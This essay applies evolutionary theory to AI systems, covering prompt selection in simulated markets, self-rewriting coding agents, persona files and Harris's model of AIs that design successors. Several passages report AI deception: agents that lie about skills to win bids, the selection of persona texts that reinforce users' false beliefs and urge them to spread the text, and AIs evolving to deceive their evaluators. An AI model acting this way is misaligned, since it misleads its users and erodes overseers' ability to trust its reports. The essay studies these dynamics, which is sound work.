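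Rainey thinks AI could make it easier for companies to reproduce. If a business stored its procedures, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, its owner could copy the system to a new place and hire people to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one in ways that it could pass on again. Market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most descendants like themselves. Staff might keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

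### Selection without reproduction

Some theorists deny that selection needs reproduction. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, replace heredity with what they call memory, the stability of a population's make-up over time. Heredity, a relation between parents and offspring, is one way to produce memory. Another way is for members of a population to alter their surroundings so that more members like them appear. Biologists call this niche construction, and their usual example is a beaver's dam, which benefits later beavers. On this account, a thing's fitness is its capacity to raise the proportion of similar things in the population by interacting with its environment.

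The researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation. Two types of unit, A and B, appeared at random in a small space, somewhat as molecules might form in the pores of a rock on the sea floor. No unit produced another. The environment at first produced B twice as fast as A, but each A made a lasting change to the environment that made further A's more likely. At regular intervals, an extinction removed every unit but left the changes to the environment in place. When resources were unlimited and only A could alter the environment, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions.

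In other runs, B had different advantages. When each B lasted 20 time steps and each A only 10, A still took over if only A could alter its surroundings. When both types could do so and A was twice as good at it, the two remained about equally common. The last set of runs used a grid of 100 spaces, only one of which produced A's at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring space instead of disappearing. A was the more common type across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

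The simulation shows that the idea is consistent, not that it describes any real population. In the program, a rule makes new A's more likely when there are already A's. Nobody has measured a comparable effect for companies, but it is easy to imagine one. A successful AI company trains engineers, attracts investors to its kind of business and persuades other companies to write software that works with its products. If it went bankrupt, those people and that software would remain, and the next company to enter the market might find it easiest to offer something similar. Papale and colleagues expect their theory to apply to cultural phenomena, though they develop it only for the origin of life.

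Papale and colleagues' account would let a population of companies undergo natural selection without stretching "reproduction" to cover growth. It also makes selection easier to find, so we learn less from finding it. The simulation adds no new types, so it can only change the proportions of existing ones. Papale and colleagues accept this, and say that the population must be renewed for selection to help explain new traits. If a few large AI companies only grew or shrank, some existing routines could become more common. For selection to build new routines, the industry would need a supply of new companies, or old ones that kept revising what they did.

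### Could humans and AI form a single unit?

The largest proposed unit includes people. Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued in the journal PNAS in 2025 that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, meaning a whole that natural selection acts on as a unit. They had in mind events such as the origin of complex cells, when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and can no longer live alone. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their imagined future as one in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI might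 become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

People and a tool they depend on form a new individual only if the combination varies, reproduces and passes on its own characteristics. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment showing that an outside rule can give a combination these properties. His laboratory mixed red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the researchers chose 30 of the mixtures and used two samples from each to start the next 60. This procedure made the mixtures reproduce, which they could not do by themselves. When the researchers chose at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to yellow, which indicates equal numbers of red and green, mixed communities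 survived.

Rainey suggests that a law could do the same for humans and AI by requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. This would not require adding anything to human genes. If some pairings of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the pairings, and over generations each partner could come to depend on the other. He thinks this would be easy to arrange, and worries that governments or religious groups might use the copying to influence behaviour.

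Rainey's 2026 article contrasts this parent-to-child inheritance with two other possibilities. AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves and then enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other. Or AI might remain a lasting system that people retrain and update, and that affects which humans and societies do well, while the combination of humans and AI never reproduces. He places current language models in this last category, which he calls "persistence without descent". It can alter human evolution but does not create a new individual. He warns that if a new individual did arise, having made AI would not guarantee humans control of it, and they could end up in the position of the mitochondria. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the article sets out conditions and does not predict that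 anyone will meet them.

Today's human–AI pairs meet the conditions for natural selection only weakly. The pairs vary because people use different assistants with different stored notes, but millions of those assistants run on the same weights. Rainey and Hochberg point out that AI already affects people's choice of partner, education and careers. But selection would act on the pairs only if such effects led users of some systems to have more children than users of others, which is a much stronger claim.

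Inheritance is even weaker, because developers update most assistants centrally. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps, and that children often get their parents' subscriptions, but a child's inherited assistant would soon run on the same new model as everybody else's. After a few updates, little besides its notes and settings would resemble the parents' assistant any more closely than the neighbours'.

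## Could prompts, deployed agents or personas be the units?

An assistant's notes and settings are much easier to pass on than a partnership between a person and an AI. They are part of the text and code around a model, which people copy and edit all the time without changing the weights.

Each conversation starts a new instance of the model, which combines the weights with a system prompt and whatever the user types. Some instances do better than others, but success doesn't usually help them reproduce. An instance that tutors a pupil in fractions stops running when the pupil closes the window, however well it explained them. Nearly all instances leave no descendants, just as the DNA in a chicken's wing isn't passed on to its chicks.

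An instance could still pass on what distinguishes it from other agents that run on identical weights. Its owner may reuse its system prompt for another agent, or copy its tools and the code that connects them to the model. The instance may write notes in a memory file that the next one will read. Its words may also end up on the internet, where people paste them into other conversations and developers collect them as training data.

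Researchers can also build simulations in which instances reproduce. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents need energy to stay alive and can use a fixed amount of it to create another agent, which inherits the parent's personality traits with mutations. Outside such simulations, people or ordinary software usually do the copying.

### Prompts in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition could change system prompts when no agent knew what the competition rewarded. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The researchers had the model write these prompts by rewriting a two-sentence ancestor prompt, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic service and should submit a number.

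In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as 60,494 × 65,125 minus 15,306 × 43,936. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The remaining rules depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

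The software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To make a replacement, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction didn't mention the market. The agents never learned the rules, their results or the possibility of bankruptcy, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan how to survive.

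At the start, agents answered correctly 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start bankrupted it. In the token market, an agent that used 310 tokens per answer lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. These are the averages:

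| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding prompts (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

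The prompts had changed accordingly. Late in the accuracy market, they contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations", while those late in the token market contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The collapse to 10% is the most important result, because the token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, which was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets. Selection for brevity was therefore also selection *of* wrong answers, just as the toy that sorted balls by size also sorted them by colour.

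A real customer would probably notice that nine in ten answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't bother to. Companies nearly always care about token costs, so the same pressure could reduce quality wherever quality is harder to see than cost.

In this experiment, the prompt is the replicator because it gets copied, and the running agent is the interactor because it earns the money. The link between them is much tighter than in most commercial products, because each agent has exactly one prompt and nothing else about the agent varies.

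### Telling selection from biased mutation

A language model changes prompts in systematic ways when it rewrites them. For example, it might tend to add advice about being careful because it has seen many prompts that contain such advice. Prompts would then contain more of this advice each time the model rewrote them, even if careful agents had no advantage. In the Price equation this is transmission change, but anyone who looked only at the accuracy market could easily mistake it for selection.

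The neutral condition addresses this problem. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and descended from one another, but nothing about a prompt affected its chance of being copied. Any change must therefore have come from biased rewriting or drift.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests (p = 0.117). The corrected result isn't good evidence that mutation bias was absent, because ten runs are few and 29 percentage points is a large rise. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some mutation bias.

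Without the neutral condition, the whole 57-point rise in the accuracy market would have seemed due to selection. The accuracy market finished only 27 points above the neutral condition, though the difference was still significant. That difference probably understates the effect of selection. The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while fewer than one a round went bankrupt in the accuracy market, so biased rewriting had more opportunities to raise accuracy in the neutral condition. The accuracy market's higher token use did not differ significantly from the neutral condition's.

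The evidence for selection is clearest in the token market, where accuracy and token use both fell, although they tended to rise when copying was random. The family trees are also evidence of selection, because in eight of the ten token-market runs all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The two conditions replaced agents at nearly the same rate, so this difference can't be due to faster turnover.

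An earlier experiment shows why the control matters. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

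Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, while those based on GPT-4o became less cooperative and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Claude's success depended on how much the first generation gave. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation took hold, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where it failed.

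Generosity could increase over generations in two ways. Generous agents might become richer and survive, which is selection, or new agents might write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, which is transmission change. Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both in their best Claude run. In six generations, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, but newcomers were also frequently more generous than the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes did not rule out a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could deliberately aim to be in it, unlike the agents in the arithmetic market.

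The market experiment has limits, most of which Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. Their agents never traded or communicated, so the design is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with money as the score. Pilgrim and colleagues showed, as they intended, that one set of conditions is sufficient for agents to evolve. The experiment provides no evidence about how often companies replace failing prompts with altered copies of profitable ones.

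Prompts could also spread without bankruptcies if users copied one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a language model and an attitude to give it, then imitate users whose agents do well. Each choice has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Over 2,000 generations, the population fluctuates around a favoured combination without settling on it. In such a population, a model could become more common because of the attitude users happened to pair it with.

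### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents write their successors' code, as in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The original Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with a test. It began with a single programming agent, which had a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never changed, so the agents could inherit changes only through the code around the model.

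In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies records of its own performance on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chance falls with each child it has, so the system may pick a mediocre agent with no children over a good one with many.

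This population is unusual because its members never die. Every agent that enters the archive stays there and always has some chance of producing a child. Fitness therefore depends entirely on reproduction, the reverse of Godfrey-Smith's culling example, in which individuals die at different rates and none reproduce.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were the sort an engineer might make, such as letting agents view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, or try several solutions and choose the best.

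Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so gains in programming skill could not improve later changes. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Both did worse than the full system. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

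These comparisons show that keeping many variants helps. They don't show how much favouring the higher-scoring ones helps, because neither version chose parents from the archive regardless of score, which would be the equivalent of the neutral condition in the arithmetic market. Without that condition, one can't tell how much of the gain came from selection and how much from the agents' skill at improving code.

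The experiment does show that the surrounding code can be a unit separate from the weights. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the scores were 23% and 33%. The evolved code improved performance with weights it had never run on before, though much more with one model than with the other.

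*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring clades. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, so an agent that performs poorly can still do well in the search if its descendants are excellent. The unit of selection is therefore closer to a whole lineage than to a single agent. In both systems, people choose the benchmarks and the rule for picking parents, and the agents cannot alter that rule.

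Agents can also revise themselves without any competition over which of them gets copied. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents based on six models bid for contracts in 50 fictional business scenarios. The client could read the bids but could not check whether a bidder had the skills it claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

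| | Bids won, before | Bids won, after | Turns with deception, before | Turns with deception, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory is a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and winning prompts left no more copies than losing ones. In the Price equation, the covariance term is therefore zero and the entire change is transmission change. The revision also didn't create the deception, since the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before it.

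Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a Darwinian explanation of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness to be heritable. Copying the winning instructions into new agents would be a first step toward meeting these conditions. Another result suggests that deceptive instructions might do well in such a population. When the researchers encouraged deception during the revision in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen then won every bid in nine new ones. When they encouraged honesty, Qwen won 67%. But the clients could not remember who had cheated them, and such memory is one of the main reasons honesty is an advantage in business.

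### Memory files and text left behind

Many agents keep files that outlast any one instance. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, includes a file called SOUL.md that describes an agent's character and goals. The program adds its text to the system prompt whenever the agent starts. The new instance has no memory of the last one, but it inherits any edits the last one made to the file.

It is unclear how faithfully such a file transmits behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research in which agents' behaviour depended mainly on SOUL.md and little on social feedback, but also documented cases of personality drift in agents that could edit the file. *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 agents on the AI social network Moltbook, found that agents matched their stated personas only weakly, and even less as they interacted more.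 After an agent's post received many upvotes, its later posts tended to move away from its persona. Copying a persona file might therefore produce an agent that resembles the original at first but soon diverges from it.

Ideas can also pass from one agent's files to another's. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. In one setting, two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files. An agent that had taken up the idea then met a new agent, and the process repeated for up to ten meetings.

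Some ideas survived the whole chain largely intact, while others kept spreading as their content changed. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. Another lost its stance on AI rights and kept only the practice of recognising the next mind in a chain. Agents retold the ideas in their own words and often blended them with the character described in their own files. The rate of spread did not fall as the content faded, so agents inherited the tendency to pass something on more reliably than they inherited the original belief.

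An idea that one in four agents accepts will multiply if each agent that accepts it meets more than four others. At present this seems easy to prevent. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and the most capable models tended to resist them. Papadopoulos and colleagues created the ideas deliberately, by testing many versions and altering the ones that spread best. Their experiments show that agents can carry replicators in their files, but not that such replicators have arisen on their own.

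Text can even carry traits between models from different companies. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and argumentative persona known as Sydney. Microsoft changed the product within weeks, and later conversations could not continue from the old ones. But people had published Sydney's conversations, journalists and bloggers had discussed them, and this text entered the training data of later models.

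In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked 12 models to write children's stories, sometimes after telling them only "You are Sydney". The newer models could imitate the persona. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had badly configured how the program chose its words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no such fault but used similar repetition when it wrote as Sydney, so an accident of one system's settings had apparently become a heritable trait.

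The inheritance is loose, since later models learned from commentary about Sydney as well as from its own words. Milička and Bednářová do not compare Sydney with other personas from the same period, but it may have survived because it was so strange, since a polite chatbot would have given people less to write about. If so, Sydney's strangeness helped its text spread even after Microsoft changed Bing so that users could no longer bring out the persona.

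### Personas that users spread

In spring 2025, some ChatGPT users began to report that their assistant had "awakened". Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and found a recurring pattern in which the assistant took on a persona that claimed to be self-aware, wrote mystically about spirals and recursion, and encouraged the user to publish its work. Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced false beliefs, but she also found harmless cases and at least one in which a persona seemed to have prevented a suicide.

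Users copied two kinds of text in particular, called seeds and spores. Seeds are short prompts meant to bring out a persona of this kind in any conversation. Spores are longer records of a specific persona that let a user recreate it later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half produced something similar.

The evidence for copying is good. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas led users into projects, such as spreading spores, in about 30% of cases. Users also pasted their AI's words into replies so that two AIs could converse, and one user joked that they had become "copy and paste bots".

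There is also evidence of variation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. If the user kept the wording that worked best, this was selection on a very small scale.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's, argues that the replicator is the pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. This fits the distinction between replicators and interactors, because users talk to the persona but copy the text. It also means that a persona's apparent intentions are weak evidence of the effects of the text behind it. For example, a gentle persona that asks only for friendship could belong to a pattern that spreads by taking over its users' lives.

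The evidence for selection among these texts is much weaker. Demonstrating selection would require showing that users copied some seeds more than others because of differences between them, and Lopez's examples don't include such a comparison. The personas may share themes because GPT-4o, the model behind most of the cases, tended to produce those themes, which is a simpler explanation than a successful lineage.

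Several of Lopez's own observations support this. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. The themes seemed to arise independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own insights. If one model gives thousands of people the same persona, the personas will look alike even if none descends from another. The arithmetic market has the same problem, since a model's habits in rewriting prompts could look like selection.

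The experiments on mind viruses by Papadopoulos and colleagues also support it. Language about consciousness, resonance and persistence kept appearing in the ideas the researchers evolved, largely regardless of topic. This language did not seem strictly necessary for the ideas to spread. The researchers suggest that models may simply associate it with ideas that spread.

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that the personas have essentially no reproductive loop, because training produced them and nothing they do changes the weights. Another replies that companies with popular models gain resources and reuse similar methods and data in the next model. The first commenter's objection is too strong for seeds and spores, because people do copy them. It is more convincing when applied to GPT-4o's tendency to produce the personas.

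GPT-4o itself is a partial example of selection on weights. When OpenAI retired it in August 2025, many users grieved as if for a friend or lover and campaigned for its return. OpenAI restored it within days, but later retired it again. Users' attachment kept the model in service longer, which counts towards fitness in the sense of being kept in use.

Any explanation of why these texts spread also has to include users' beliefs. A commenter on Lopez's essay compares her approach to describing Christianity as an unusual text that infects its readers, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. People who think a conscious being needs their help have an ordinary reason to share its messages. Selection could still be at work, since flowers that attract bees spread partly because of what bees prefer. But a theory of which texts will spread has to explain what makes people believe them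 and want to pass them on.

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting on particular websites. If the personas still look much the same by then, that would count against strong selection. The comments contain only rough evidence about what has happened since. A moderator of one Reddit forum estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and another commenter who revisited a set of earlier cases found only about half still active. A decline after GPT-4o's retirement would be expected if that model had been the main source, but these figures don't separate the cases by kind, so they can't show whether strains had begun to diverge.

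## Is it still selection when the descendants are designed?

AI developers choose many of a new model's traits in advance, whereas wolves can't choose how long their cubs' legs will be. Developers can also make large changes all at once, such as replacing the architecture. AI systems now do some of this work themselves. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

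This suggests an objection to explaining AI systems by selection. Selection explains the wolf's long legs because nothing else was consistently making legs longer. If engineers set out to make a model good at programming and succeed, their work seems to explain the skill, which may leave little for selection among finished models to explain.

Selection still occurs when the successors are deliberately designed. The selection term in the Price equation depends only on the parents' traits and on how many successors each parent has, so redesigning the successors changes the transmission term and leaves the selection term as it was, as in the earlier example of two chatbots. The objection is therefore about which term is larger, and design can easily make the transmission term larger.

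Biologists can usually ignore the average difference between parents and offspring, which is very small because genetic mutations are rare and random with respect to what would be useful. If a sea animal's descendants become steadily more streamlined, selection is the only plausible cause. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that this reasoning fails for culture, because people change what they learn in consistent directions.

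He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who on average reproduced the songs accurately. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the less predictable notes. In the third, singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh this advantage. Songs became simpler in much the same way in all three versions, although selection caused the change in the first, was absent from the second and opposed the change in the third.

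The average skill of AI models could rise for different reasons. Customers might abandon weak models, or developers might improve every model equally. Average skill could rise even if most customers chose weaker models because they were cheaper, as long as developers improved all the models fast enough. Rising scores alone would not show which of these had happened.

Experiments with people show that stories can change in systematic ways without any selection. In one common design, a person hears a story and retells it to the next person, who retells it to another, and so on. Every version has exactly one successor, so all versions have equal fitness. Nettle reports that similar experiments have produced grammatical regularities, as well as rhythms found in music around the world.

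### Guided variation and selective copying

Researchers who study human culture have argued about this for decades. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson distinguished two ways a useful practice can spread. In guided variation, people improve a practice by trial and error or by thinking about it, and others learn the improved version. In selective copying, which Boyd and Richerson called direct bias, people compare existing versions and adopt the one they prefer. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) gives the example of parents who choose a baby's name from the names already in use.

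Only selective copying resembles natural selection. It requires different versions to choose from, whereas guided variation works even if everyone starts with the same version. If every AI company sold an identical model, customers would have nothing to choose between, but engineers could still improve the model.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues think models of culture rely too heavily on selection. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) point out that people often reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. For example, a student taking notes will usually correct a lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking, and fishermen imagine how a differently shaped hook would work before they make one. If many people alter things in the same direction, their versions converge on what Claidière and colleagues call an attractor,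 even if nobody copies faithfully.

They illustrate this with two pronunciations of "data" in an imaginary English-speaking community. Each use of the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" leads to five more uses of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", because some listeners adapt it to English. Each use of "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Almost everyone says "dar-ta" at first, but after 40 rounds "day-ta" accounts for 86% of uses.

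In the Price equation, selection favours "dar-ta" because it has more descendants, 9 per use compared with 5.1. Once the proportions settle, selection adds about 8 percentage points to the share of "dar-ta" each round, and transmission change removes the same amount. "Dar-ta" is still in the minority because so many of its descendants have the other pronunciation. Licences on Hugging Face may have behaved similarly, since a very popular model could have a restrictive licence that disappeared among its descendants.

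Claidière and colleagues conclude that "Darwinian" can mean several things, each narrower than the last:

1. Culture is a population of items whose types become more or less common.
2. The present mix of types depends largely on the earlier mix.
3. Items vary, reproduce and differ in fitness, and their offspring resemble them.
4. The resemblance comes from replication.

They think culture generally fits the first two descriptions, but the third and fourth only in some cases. They treat selection as one kind of attraction, the kind in which a type becomes common mainly by producing more of itself.

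Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this makes "attraction" cover every kind of directional change. They prefer to reserve the word for changes that people make as they pass something on, and to treat these changes and selective copying as two ends of a continuum. Where a case falls on that continuum is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on how closely one looks. This seems true of AI as well. Engineers who adopt a mixture-of-experts layer rewrite the code and change the details, but viewed in less detail, the same layer has passed from company to company for years.

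Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for cases where selection plays a prominent role in producing useful features. He contrasts Darwin with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who proposed a theory of evolution half a century earlier. Lamarck proposed that organisms inherit acquired traits and also that they change in directions that meet their needs. The second process would be transmission change. On Nettle's usage, AI systems could undergo natural selection in the minimal sense even if their evolution was more Lamarckian than Darwinian.

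Comparing the two terms has a limitation, because design can itself be a response to past selection. Suppose a company notices that blunt models have lost customers and trains its next model to be agreeable. The retraining counts as transmission change in the Price equation, but the company would not have done it if blunt models had kept their customers. Nettle makes a similar point about people, whose habits of changing what they learn may come from genetic selection on the human mind. A large transmission term therefore shows that design caused most of the change in that generation, but not why the designers wanted that change.

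### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

A formal model can follow design and selection over many generations, which the Price equation alone cannot do. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions about natural selection without such a model. He asked for one that assumes people will, at least at first, reproduce the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to assume that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff.

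Harris's model of 2026 has no contracts, but people do control which AIs reproduce. Each generation has two steps:

1. Every AI program proposes successors. How likely it is to propose each one depends on the program itself, and people cannot change this.
2. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. This amount is the program's fitness.

Harris arranges the possible programs in a tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might propose. A line of descent never returns to an earlier program. In standard biological models of mutation, by contrast, a mutation can reverse and a population can settle into a stable mix of types. The tree also has no practical size limit, because the number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

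Even in biology, the fittest variant does not always win. It may sit on a fitness peak so narrow that a typical mutation knocks its offspring off, and a population on a lower but wider peak can then take over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. When fitness depends on two traits, Harris's formula gives a long-run growth rate of 0.38 for a peak of height 1 that is about as wide as a typical mutation is large, and 0.54 for a peak of height 0.6 that is ten times as wide.

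Descendants matter even more if one generation can differ greatly from the next. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three, B's line leads 4 to 3, and after ten it leads 512 to 3.

Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's line after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

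g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A program's exponent is the average factor by which its line multiplies per generation in the long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant cannot have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

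Selection in this model therefore favours programs that design successful successors, even over programs that are more successful themselves. This weakens the original objection, because when AIs do the designing, selection can act on design skill as a heritable trait, at least to the extent that good designers produce other good designers.

### When does fitness rise?

Fisher's theorem rules out a fall in average fitness only if transmission change is zero, and in Harris's model that change can be large and negative. If each program has only one possible successor, with half its fitness, fitness falls towards zero and selection has no alternatives to act on. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design worse successors, but points out that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success.

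Harris proves that if every program has a reasonable chance, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run growth rate cannot be lower than η times the highest fitness that programs in the tree can reach. This doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise. If η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2, the lower bound is only 0.2, and average fitness may go up and down forever.

A stronger condition, η-locking, does make fitness converge to the maximum. Every program must have a chance of at least η of proposing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. Fitness must also have an upper limit.

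Suppose again that η is 10% and the limit is 2. A locked line multiplies by its fitness each generation, so one with a fitness of 1.95 outgrows any program with a fitness of 1.9 or less. An unlocked program might have a fitness of almost 2, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies, so its other successors multiply by at most 1.8. Locked lines with a fitness above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else. The same holds for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

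The theorem does not give a timescale for this. In the example, a line with a fitness of 1.95 would grow only about 13 times as much over 100 generations as a line with a fitness of 1.9.

Locking works because it restores exact heredity. With no transmission change, selection among locked copies can only raise their average fitness, by Fisher's theorem. The share of programs still redesigning themselves shrinks towards zero. Developers can easily meet part of the condition, because they can store a model's weights and return to them if a successor disappoints. But a locked copy in Harris's model keeps its fitness for ever, while a real AI model that wins many customers this year may win few next year, when people expect more.

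The upper limit on fitness also matters because, without one, a new program could be so successful that its descendants swamp every earlier locked line, even if most of those descendants are useless. Harris shows that this can happen repeatedly. Average fitness can then climb higher and higher while a large share of the population has a fitness of zero.

### Deception in Harris's model

High fitness is good for people only if people give computing power to useful AIs. Harris considers a case in which an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. If capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, only an AI with the maximum of both reaches 13. Under η-locking with limited fitness, the population converges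 on AIs that are both maximally capable and maximally deceptive.

Harris suggests giving out computing power according to automated tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still evolve ways to cheat the tests, but there would be no specific reward for deceiving people.

Harris has shown what follows if deception increases fitness, but whether it does depends heavily on what evaluators reward. If they often detected deception and withheld computing power from the AIs responsible, honesty could be the fittest strategy, and the same theorem would then predict honest AIs. The result could also change if learning to deceive made an AI worse at other tasks, since deception and capability would no longer evolve independently.

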